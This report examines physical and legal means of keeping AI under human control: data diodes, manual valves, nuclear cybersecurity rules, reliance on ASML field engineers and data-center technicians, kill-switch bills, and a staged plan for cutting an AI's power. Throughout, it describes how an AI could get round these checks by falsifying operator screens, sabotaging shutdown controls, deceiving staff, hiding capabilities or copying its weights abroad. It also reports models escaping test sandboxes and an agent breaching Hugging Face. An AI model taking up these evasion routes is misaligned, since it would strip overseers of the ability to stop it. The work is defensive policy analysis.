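An ordinary fiber-optic link often uses two glass fibers, one for each direction, with a light source and a light sensor at each end. A typical data diode has only one fiber, with the light source on the control network and the sensor on the office network.

A data diode can send a pump's pressure reading from a control computer to an office computer as flashes of light. A sensor on the office side turns the flashes back into an electrical signal, and the office computer displays the reading. The diode cannot carry a command back because it has no light source on the office side and no sensor on the control side. An AI system that took over every computer in the office still could not send a command through the diode, because software cannot add the missing parts.

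The drawback of this protection is that the sender cannot tell whether its messages arrived, so it may send each one several times. If it sends three copies and the link loses one message in 1,000 at random, all three will be lost only once in a billion times. But a broken fiber loses every copy, so the office computer should raise an alarm whenever the data stops. Staff at the plant also need a telephone, since their own screens cannot show whether anyone outside has seen a warning.

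A diode protects only the link it sits on. If the plant's operators also want to receive schedules or instructions automatically, they might add a second diode facing inward. The two diodes together make a two-way link, so outside software can send commands again.

The outgoing data can also help an attacker. An AI system that sees a pump's real vibration readings could write a convincing work order telling a technician to shut the pump down. The diode would block a false command sent to the pump, but the technician could still receive the false work order.

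### Controls with no data connection

A hand-operated valve needs no software, so it has no software flaws. But many large industrial valves have both a handwheel and a motor. If the motor still has power and can be controlled over a network, software could close the valve again after someone has opened it by hand. The valve counts as a non-networked control only if a worker can disconnect the motor.

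Someone also has to reach the valve in time. Relying on that may be acceptable for a cooling pipe if there are ten minutes to spare, but an emergency reactor shutdown has to happen faster, so reactors have a directly wired switch in the control room.

Analog wiring can carry information without a digital connection. In a common industrial arrangement, a sensor sends its reading as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, so on a scale of 0 to 100 degrees, 12 milliamps means 50 degrees. This current can move a needle on a gauge, but it cannot carry a program or a stolen password. The protection is incomplete because some modern instruments send digital messages over the same wire, and because a controller that acts on the reading will respond to a false one if an attacker has tampered with the sensor.

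### What the reactor rules require

The main American rule on isolating reactor computers is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, which dates from 2009. It requires a plant's owner to provide "high assurance" that computers and networks used for safety, security and emergency preparedness are adequately protected. It also covers support systems whose failure would harm any of these functions. The owner must identify what needs protecting, build several layers of defense and plan how to recover from an attack.

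Air gaps and data diodes appear in the NRC's guidance but not in the rule, and owners may use other methods if they can justify them. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the guide that the agency issued the following year, describes an acceptable design with five security levels. Computers for safety and security functions belong on Level 4, the most secure. Data may flow only outward, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers that owners enforce this with hardware, using a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other.

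Under the draft, owners should refuse communications that start at a lower level, but they may permit one if they fully justify it and analyze the risk. The NRC says a diode alone is not adequate protection, because an attack could come through suppliers, portable media, wireless connections or someone inside the plant.

The strictest arrangement in the draft is "digital isolation," in which a device has no digital path to any other digital device. The NRC does not require digital isolation, but says it meets many of the rule's requirements and gives analog communication as one way to achieve it.

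The high-voltage grid has weaker rules. NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to put important control systems inside a defined boundary and block traffic that they have not specifically allowed. Remote users must generally connect through an intermediate computer and provide a second form of identification. These are firewall-type protections, and companies can comply without installing data diodes.

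The NRC is now trying to make its own rules more flexible. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would come with a new version of the guide that has about 19% fewer cybersecurity controls. The NRC says the cuts would shift attention from general "cybersecurity hygiene" to safety and security. Like the microreactor rule, it was still a proposal in late October.

Applicants for new plants could also choose a second cybersecurity rule, written by the NRC for advanced reactors, that bases protection on the possible consequences of an attack. The NRC's draft guide to the rule, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers two main kinds of harm, radiological sabotage and physical intrusion. The rule has the same weakness as the new crew rules, since a small reactor that could release little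 radiation might need little isolation, regardless of what it powers.

Both the old rule and the new proposal also assume a limited attacker. Plants have to withstand attacks up to a "design basis threat," which the NRC says focuses on attackers who are not working for a state. An AI system capable enough to attempt a takeover might be a much better hacker than that, so compliance with the rule would be weak evidence that a plant could keep it out. This is less of a problem for a hardware diode than for a firewall, because greater hacking skill does not let software send light without a transmitter.

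### Official advice on AI in control systems

Newer government advice, unlike the reactor rules, was written with AI in mind. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) jointly with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems because the models can invent plausible but false information.

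They recommend that the control network push data out to the AI system, so the AI never needs a standing connection into that network. When data must reach a business network, they advise one-way transfer and a monitored holding area. Their example is an AI system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It has read-only access to plant data, and people decide what to do with its recommendations.

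Read-only access, however, can be enforced by either a software account permission or a hardware diode. An AI system that takes over the account server might be able to grant itself more access, but it could not do this with a diode, which has no permission to change. The agencies' advice would be stronger if it required diodes, but it leaves the choice to owners.

They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Owners should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. This is particularly useful against deception, since an AI system may be able to falsify what the screens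 show without being able to change what a technician hears.

All of this advice is voluntary and mainly addresses unreliable AI and human hackers. Some of it would be less effective against an AI system that is trying to mislead its operators. A person who approves every recommendation after a quick look at the AI's own explanation adds little protection.

### Why isolation wears away

Companies usually abandon isolation through a series of exceptions, each made for a sensible reason, rather than through a single decision. When a machine fails, the engineer who understands it may work for the manufacturer on another continent. Letting that engineer connect remotely could save a day of production, and makers of chip tools already diagnose some faults this way. If the company leaves the connection in place for next time, it has permanently weakened its isolation.

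Software updates create a harder problem because refusing them leaves known flaws unfixed. For equipment behind a diode, the NRC's draft guide calls for measures to ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it in transit. These checks would miss new malware that the manufacturer had unknowingly included, which could happen if a misaligned AI wrote part of the update.

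Demand for data also creates pressure to connect equipment to outside networks. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask whether the device can run without continuous internet access and whether the operator can turn the AI off. A buyer with few suppliers to choose from may not find a device that meets these conditions.

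An AI system that only makes predictions can work with outgoing data, but one that controls equipment also has to send commands in. In 2018, Google announced that a cloud-based AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centers, with local safety checks and a way for operators to take back control. A diode that only lets data out would have blocked the system's commands. Companies that want the energy savings therefore have a reason to avoid this stronger barrier in data centers, where people might need to stop a misaligned AI.

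American nuclear plants currently have to process sensitive security documents on standalone computers. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting staff view them from networked computers, with the files stored on a protected system. The NRC argues that the present rule is a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured. The proposal applies only to documents, but plant owners could make the same argument for connecting control systems to networks.

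People can also be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Real isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment.

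The best remedy for forgotten connections is to look for them. The NRC's draft guide describes inspectors starting at a protected device and following every cable to its end, with electronic checks where that is impractical. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone adds a connection and forgets to remove it. After five years without an inspection, the chance that the site has at least one is about 45%:

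1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

If inspectors find and remove every such connection once a year, the chance never rises above about 11%. A company that installs a diode and then stops checking for other routes may have much less protection than it thinks.

### What software cannot do alone

Operators can't rely on a firewall to stop a very capable AI system, because the AI might get past it with software or a stolen password. A hardware diode, an unplugged cable and a valve with no working motor can all stop commands from outside, however good the AI is at hacking. None of them helps if the AI is already running on the control network, as it would be in a data center that lets an AI system manage its cooling. Such a data center should at least keep the main power breaker on a separate mechanical control.

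An attacker can still get past physical barriers by corrupting or deceiving the staff who can reach them, since a technician can plug in a cable, install an infected update or follow false instructions to turn a valve. As with emergency breakers, any one person should be able to unplug a connection, but adding one or installing an update should take two people. Staff should also practice running the equipment with the cable unplugged. Otherwise they may hesitate to unplug it when they need to, for fear of causing the failure they are trying to prevent.

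## Field engineers in chip factories and technicians in data centers

Some chip and data-center operations depend on people even though no safety rule requires it. Chip factories rely on engineers from the companies that made their machines, and data centers rely on technicians who replace broken parts. In October 2022, new American rules led equipment makers to withdraw engineers from Chinese factories, which gives some evidence of how much the factories need them.

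### What a field service engineer does

ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced chip factories need, sends its own engineers to look after them. ASML's *Field Service Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for a job on its inspection machines, lists the support department's duties as installation, qualification, repair, maintenance and passing on know-how to the customer. On an EUV machine, the work divides roughly like this:

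| Task | What needs hands at the machine | What someone elsewhere could do |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Position and connect the modules | Plan the sequence and check test results |
| Calibration | Load test wafers and adjust parts that software can't move | Measure printing errors and calculate corrections |
| Part replacement | Remove a worn part and fit a new one without contaminating the machine | Predict when the part will fail |
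| Diagnosis | Inspect and swap suspect parts | Study sensor data and decide what to try next |

Installation takes the most people. The first machine of the newest EUV generation reached Intel in about 250 crates, and according to press reports, 250 engineers would need six months to assemble it. The engineers then print test patterns, measure the errors and make corrections until each layer of a chip lines up with the layer below to within about a nanometer.

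The light source wears out as it runs, because debris from the molten tin gradually dulls the mirror that collects the light. Engineers have to replace the mirror and the device that produces the tin droplets, then recheck the calibration.

Diagnosis depends most on experience. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a working day for Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Arizona. At 7 a.m. he reads the night team's report on the past 12 hours. When a machine is down, first-line engineers work on it in the factory while he studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. If they can't fix it, specialists in particular modules step in. Alameda specializes in the equipment that positions the wafer and the patterned mask. Local staff solve about 95% of problems, and he can ask a regional support network for help with the rest.

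An AI system could plausibly take over much of the work in the third column before any robot could do the work in the second. The engineer in the factory would then be left to do physical work and follow instructions.

### Why the makers hold the knowledge and parts

According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, about 900 suppliers provide parts for its products. The German optics company ZEISS helped develop the mirrors, which each have more than 100 precisely made layers. A chipmaker that wanted to produce its own spare parts would therefore have to copy the work of several specialist companies as well as ASML's.

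ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories, so a chipmaker that loses ASML's service loses access to repairs as well as new parts. It also loses access to what ASML has learned from other customers. Engineers in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe contribute to a shared library of problems and solutions, while staff at a single factory see only the faults in their own machines.

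ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees out of more than 44,000 staff, and many of them work on older machines. Its service and upgrade sales reached €8.2 billion in 2025, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*, and ASML reports that they rose 26.2% that year. These sales were a quarter of ASML's total of €32.7 billion, though some of that money paid for faster machines rather than repairs. The services division of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, had sales of about $6.2 billion in fiscal 2024.

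These jobs are not disappearing yet. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that the cuts would fall on departments other than customer support, which kept growing.

Even a machine's manufacturer can lose knowledge about it. ASML introduced the PAS 5500 lithography machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documents and reverse-engineer some of its own components, partly because experienced engineers were retiring. This supports the view that unwritten knowledge matters, but also shows that a company with time, working machines and skilled people can rebuild some of what it has lost.

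### What happened when the engineers left YMTC

In October 2022, the United States barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a license to do so. The rules covered Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives.

The equipment makers reacted within days. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had started or were preparing to withdraw staff. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reported that KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of support workers and paused upgrades, and Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China* reported that support for installed equipment also stopped. S&P Global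 reported that Lam told its American employees not to serve any customer in China until further notice, while KLA ended service for production lines making advanced chips.

YMTC had expected trouble and had tried to buy every machine and spare part it could in the preceding weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. Nobody outside the company knew whether its own engineers could service the foreign machines.

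YMTC's outlook seemed bleak at first. In December, the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, and the market research firm TrendForce predicted that YMTC might leave the market for its main type of memory by 2024. The South China Morning Post reported in early 2023 that the company was cutting up to a tenth of its staff.

But YMTC kept producing and improving its chips after losing the suppliers' engineers. The analysis firm TechInsights found YMTC chips with 232 layers of memory cells on sale in 2023, and a newer generation with about 270 layers in early 2025. Industry estimates put its capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. Output might have grown faster with the suppliers' help.

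YMTC has not published an account of who took over which repairs. Its own engineers presumably did much of the routine maintenance with its stockpiled parts, and the company ordered more equipment from Chinese makers. ASML also told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but the ban on individuals didn't apply to its Dutch and Chinese staff.

In an earlier case, equipment suppliers withdrew from the memory maker Fujian Jinhua after the United States blacklisted it in October 2018, and the Financial Times reported three months later that the company would halt production. Jinhua was still setting up its first factory and had lost the help of its Taiwanese technology partner. YMTC, by contrast, already had working production lines and people who had run them for years. Outside engineers are probably hardest to replace while a factory is being built.

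Neither case involved EUV machines, because export controls have kept ASML from selling them to Chinese chipmakers. So we don't know how long an advanced factory could run them without ASML's help. Both cases also tested only whether a factory could do without particular companies, and YMTC survived because other people could do the work. An AI system that everyone refused to help would have no such substitutes unless it had robots or could force people to work.

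### The fight over servicing through 2026

The Dutch government has required licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines since 2023. These are the best lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older kind, and Chinese factories rely on them because they can't get EUV machines. American officials pressed their allies to restrict servicing as well, but ASML continued to service many machines in China and planned a parts repair center in Beijing. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, April 2026) described ASML's sales of immersion machines there as only partially restricted.

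The bill in van Gerven's title is the MATCH Act. Under a March draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), American diplomats would ask allied governments to require licenses for servicing equipment at listed factories, and to deny those licenses. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the act would automatically list every factory run by five Chinese companies, including YMTC.

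The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on April 22, but neither chamber had held a floor vote by late July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch news report that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands directly. By November 23, the act was part of the Senate's defense bill. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on chip technology, notes that the Senate version would end the servicing of immersion machines in China and estimates that about 350 are running there.

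The Dutch government objects to the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters and Bloomberg.

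Much of the argument is about whether the machines would stop running without service. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* gives the supporters' view that an unserviced machine will never run again once it breaks down, and the opposing view that Chinese engineers could learn to service the machines and find parts in China.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, takes the second view. In remarks reported by 王 (2026) in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, he said that if ASML left, someone else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand, and that factories were still running other makers' equipment after losing the original service. ASML would no longer know how its machines were running, and so would lose some control over them. Fouquet has a strong commercial reason to say this, since China provided around 30% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according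 to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, but what happened at YMTC fits his account.

The number of machines also matters, because engineers can strip one for parts to repair others. Suppose 10% of 350 machines break down each year for lack of a part that only ASML supplies. If every broken machine stays broken, about 207 will still work after five years:

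350 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 207

If engineers instead take parts from one broken machine to fix four others, they lose only 2% of the machines a year and still have about 316:

350 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 316

The 10% figure is invented, and the method fails if the same part breaks in every machine. But the example suggests that a large stock of older machines would decline slowly, so refusing to service them would be a poor way to stop them quickly in an emergency.

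Fouquet's point about control applies to AI as well. An engineer who visits a factory every day can see what it is making and whether anything looks wrong. If ASML withdrew its engineers over a false alarm, it would lose that information and encourage the factory's operator to learn to manage without them. Repeated threats to withdraw could also lead the operator to do so.

### Reports of a remote shut-off

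Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said the company had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, and that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. Neither ASML nor its customer TSMC has explained how the shut-off works, and no one has demonstrated it in public.

The report is plausible, since EUV machines run on ASML's software and ASML's engineers already study the machines' data remotely. ASML might be able to shut a machine down by changing a setting or withholding a software license, without a special device. Bloomberg also reported that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they would soon stop without ASML's spare parts. Public evidence that a shut-off exists is much weaker than evidence that the machines need maintenance.

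A remote shut-off would be less useful against an AI system. The command has to reach the machine, and an AI system that controlled the factory's network, or a worker who unplugged a cable, could block the command. A one-way data diode that protects the factory from outside hackers would also block ASML's command.

A machine could instead stop unless it received a new authorization every week, much like the AI hardware in Vitalik Buterin's "soft pause" proposal. Cutting the connection would then shut it down, but stolen signing keys would defeat this design too. A mechanical switch in the factory would avoid both problems, although someone would have to be there to use it.

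Even a perfect shut-off would act slowly on AI, because data centers could keep using the chips they already had.

### Technicians in data centers

Data center technicians replace failed processors, drives and power supplies, clean or reconnect optical cables, and fix leaks in liquid cooling. They also maintain the pumps, batteries and generators. Software can move work off a broken server, but can't repair it.

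A very large data center may need few permanent staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the first site in OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, would have about 100 full-time employees once it was built. Contractors do some of the specialist work, so the site depends on more people than its permanent staff.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models shows how often chips fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 processors, the company recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty processors or their memory caused about 220 of them. Staff had to do substantial work to restart the training only three times, because software handled the rest. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would develop a fault in a year:

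220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

If nobody replaced any chips and every fault were permanent, 62% of the chips would still work after five years. Many faults are temporary, so the real figure could be higher. Replacing chips is therefore a weak chokepoint in a crisis. Cooling and power are stronger ones, because chips can overheat within minutes if coolant stops flowing.

Robots have begun to do parts of this work. The internet company Naver uses robots to carry servers and fetch them from storage at its data center in Sejong, South Korea, which opened in 2023. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described robots for cleaning and reconnecting optical links. In 2025, the manufacturer Foxconn announced plans to use humanoid robots at a Houston factory that builds AI servers. Reuters reported that Foxconn had been training robots to insert cables, a skill that repair work also requires. None of these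 examples shows a robot finding and fixing an unfamiliar fault in a crowded rack.

The equipment is also becoming easier to repair. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a server rack with cable-free trays that it said people could assemble and service up to 18 times faster than the previous generation. A robot would need much less dexterity to slide out a tray than to untangle cables. Data centers may therefore automate repairs long before robots match human dexterity.

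### How long these chokepoints could last

Of the jobs in this section, servicing EUV machines is probably the hardest to automate. The machines are complex, mistakes are expensive, and ASML says diagnosing them still relies heavily on human expertise. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee also suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, which leaves people to deal with the machines when they go wrong.

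But the necessary knowledge can spread beyond a few experts. Just over half of ASML's employees have been there less than five years, so newcomers can learn a good deal fairly quickly if experienced colleagues teach them. ASML opened a technical training academy in Phoenix in 2025. It also offers some customers contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance themselves, according to Bloomberg's report on the shut-off. Customers that learn to do more can keep their machines running longer if ASML's engineers withdraw.

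ASML is also giving AI systems some of its knowledge. Its engineers already use AI to predict failures and chatbots to search its knowledge base, and the company is developing AI agents to diagnose faults. In 2025, it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, which is helping ASML build software tools trained on its own code and documents. For now, engineers check the AI's conclusions against the physics of the machine. If they come to rely on the AI, a misaligned system could influence the repair of every advanced lithography machine in the world, even without robots.

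The work left to people will therefore probably shrink in stages. AI could take over much of the diagnosis within a few years, while people might be needed to fit parts for much longer. Data-center repairs could be automated sooner than chip-factory repairs, because companies can redesign a server rack every year or two but keep a lithography machine for decades. ASML reports that about 95% of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and the older ones were not designed for robots to repair.

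ASML's monopoly makes the chokepoint easier to use, since one company could tell its engineers to stop work almost everywhere. But its managers and the governments that regulate them would make that decision, and an AI system would have only one company to deceive or infiltrate. The engineers might not be able to refuse on their own, especially if a customer's staff had learned to do the same repairs. ASML also has a commercial reason to reduce its need for engineers, because its customers want less downtime. It could automate the work one task at a time, and no current safety rule would require it to keep a person in the job.

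## Laws and bills on human override and cutting power to AI

Legislators have recently begun to write rules for taking back control from AI systems. Some put duties on companies that use AI to run power grids and other infrastructure, while others would let officials shut down the AI. Few have become law. Montana removed a shutdown duty from its bill before passing it, and the European Union has postponed its own.

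### How Montana's shutdown duty disappeared

In 2025, state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (SB 212), mainly to protect people's right to own and use computers. The first version also required companies to be able to switch off any AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, but the version the Montana Legislature enacted requires only a written policy.

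| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | Develop a reasonable risk management policy |
| Timing | Whenever AI controls the facility | After deploying the AI |
| Running without the AI | Have a fallback and a plan to keep operating | No requirement |
| Checks | Review and test the policy every year | No requirement |
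| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls all or part of the facility | Only systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, with many exceptions |

The first version resembled the American rules on manual controls in nuclear plants but was much vaguer. It would have required a company to have a way to take over from the AI and a tested plan for running the facility afterwards. The enacted text, now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), lets a company comply with a policy that includes no way to turn the AI off. The company must consider a recognized framework when writing the policy, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends having a way to deactivate a misbehaving system. But the company doesn't have to follow that recommendation.

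Montana's law may not cover the software that matters most. It doesn't define "consequential decision," a phrase that Colorado's AI law uses for decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan. If a Montana court read the phrase the same way, the law might not cover an AI system that opened the gates of a dam.

Montana's act also requires any government restriction on lawful computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The first version of the bill listed returning AI-controlled infrastructure to human control as one, but the enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so the state could still defend a future shutdown rule in court, but with less support from the act.

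### Oversight in California and Europe

California's SB 833, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have gone further than either version of the Montana bill. It would have required a person to watch the AI in real time and, with some exceptions, approve each action before the AI took it. But it applied only to state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure, which left out private power companies such as PG&E. The bill stalled in 2025. Another California bill, SB 1011, proposed in 2026 that people should oversee AI in power and gas networks.

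The EU's AI Act relies on overrides. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output, and stop them in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These overseers must also be able to recognize their own tendency to trust the machine too much, as Parasuraman's volunteers did when they missed engine faults.

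These duties cover AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in critical digital infrastructure. The drafters' examples include fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centers, so the duties can apply inside a data center. An AI system that only saves energy might fall outside them, depending on whether its failure could endanger people or property. The EU has postponed the date the duties start to apply from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027.

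The act does require human confirmation in one case. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The act doesn't require similar approval for actions on the power grid. There may be good reason for this, since grid equipment sometimes has to respond in a fraction of a second.

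### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill is about stopping the AI itself. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

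The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order could require the company to suspend particular users, stop the model from running or shut it down completely. Lieu describes a full shutdown as a last resort.

The company would carry out the order with its own technical controls, which the bill would require it to maintain. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, so one with the minimum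 revenue of $500 million could owe that entire amount after 25 days.

The secretary could act only after deciding that a covered incident had already occurred, but an incident need not involve any damage. Covered incidents include an AI system hiding a capability from its monitors, interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

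The main weakness is that the secretary's order goes to the company, whose shutdown controls an AI system may already have sabotaged. The bill does not require a physical switch, and it gives the secretary no authority over the electricity supply or data centers the company does not own.

The bill also leaves a gap for testing. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers companies only for AI they offer to others. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Government lawyers could argue that a test stops being structured once the AI attacks another company. The homeland security secretary could also revise by rule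 which companies and systems the act covers, but not what counts as an incident.

O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. He compares the bill to a 1990s plan for an encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The comparison has some force if the switch is remote software, since an attacker who took control of it could cut off every hospital and power company that used the model. It is much weaker for a mechanical switch, which an attacker would have to reach in person. The bill would require the secretary to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could switch to a backup or an older model.

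By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress took office in January. House Democrats had just elected him to the fourth-highest post in their leadership, so he would be better placed to reintroduce it if it failed.

### A blocked Senate bill, a governor's order and Britain's refusal

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would make companies build an emergency off button for superintelligent models (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*). He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did so on September 16 (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress might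 kill innovation if it acted before anyone understood the technology.

A company could build a shutdown switch and then decide never to use it, unless the law lets someone outside the company order a shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger such switches, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

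California Governor Gavin Newsom addressed AI shutdown in a September order. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but only a statute could authorize the state to make private companies shut down their AI.

The British government has refused to create a dedicated shutdown power. In an emergency, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when something threatens serious damage to human welfare. They could in theory order a data center to stop, but they would have to write the regulations during the crisis. No government has used this power for anything similar, and the government relied on separate legislation even for the COVID-19 pandemic.

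### Six steps for stopping an AI system

None of these proposals specifies how officials would stop an AI system if the company running it could not or would not do so. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines whether American authorities could cut the system's power. It describes an escalating series of possible responses, in which cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. In the paper's table, "deployer" means the company that puts the AI to use.

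| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut network access or cancel the AI's credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
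| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect the site from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data center operator | Officials miss a connection, or their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

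Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail. The developer might be unwilling to act, or the AI might be acting on its own in a way the developer can't stop. The AI might have turned the company's monitoring and credentials against it. Or the people in charge might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four failures by deceiving or threatening the right people, so they are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore greatly understate the risk, as it would for redundant reactor channels that run the same software.

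The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers the third step and suspending users' access. It lets the government order actions that a company could already take voluntarily. This would help if the company was unwilling to act or if people disagreed about who should decide, but it would help much less if the company had lost control of its systems.

### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

The paper's main finding is that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow and someone had to cut its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site. The rules were also written without expecting that events inside a single building would by themselves threaten people thousands of miles away.

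Emergency electricity law mostly exists to keep power flowing. The Energy Department can order companies to generate and deliver electricity in wartime or a sudden emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used authority of this kind to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A separate law allows emergency orders to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. An AI system attacking the grid might justify such an order, but one stealing from hospitals probably would not. Many state rules let a utility immediately disconnect a customer with dangerous wiring, but those rules don't clearly cover dangerous software.

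Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private companies refuse to help. An American judge can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. But government lawyers would first have to find the right building, work out whom the order should bind, and show which law the company or its AI was breaking, and they might have to rely on evidence that the AI had falsified.

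An AI system might need much less time to copy itself. If its model takes up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, a connection carrying ten gigabits a second could send it elsewhere in about 13 minutes:

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds

The new site would also need suitable chips and software, so the AI might not be able to start running there immediately. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more buildings could host the AI than could train it. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if an AI system can set itself up elsewhere before officials find it and issue an order.

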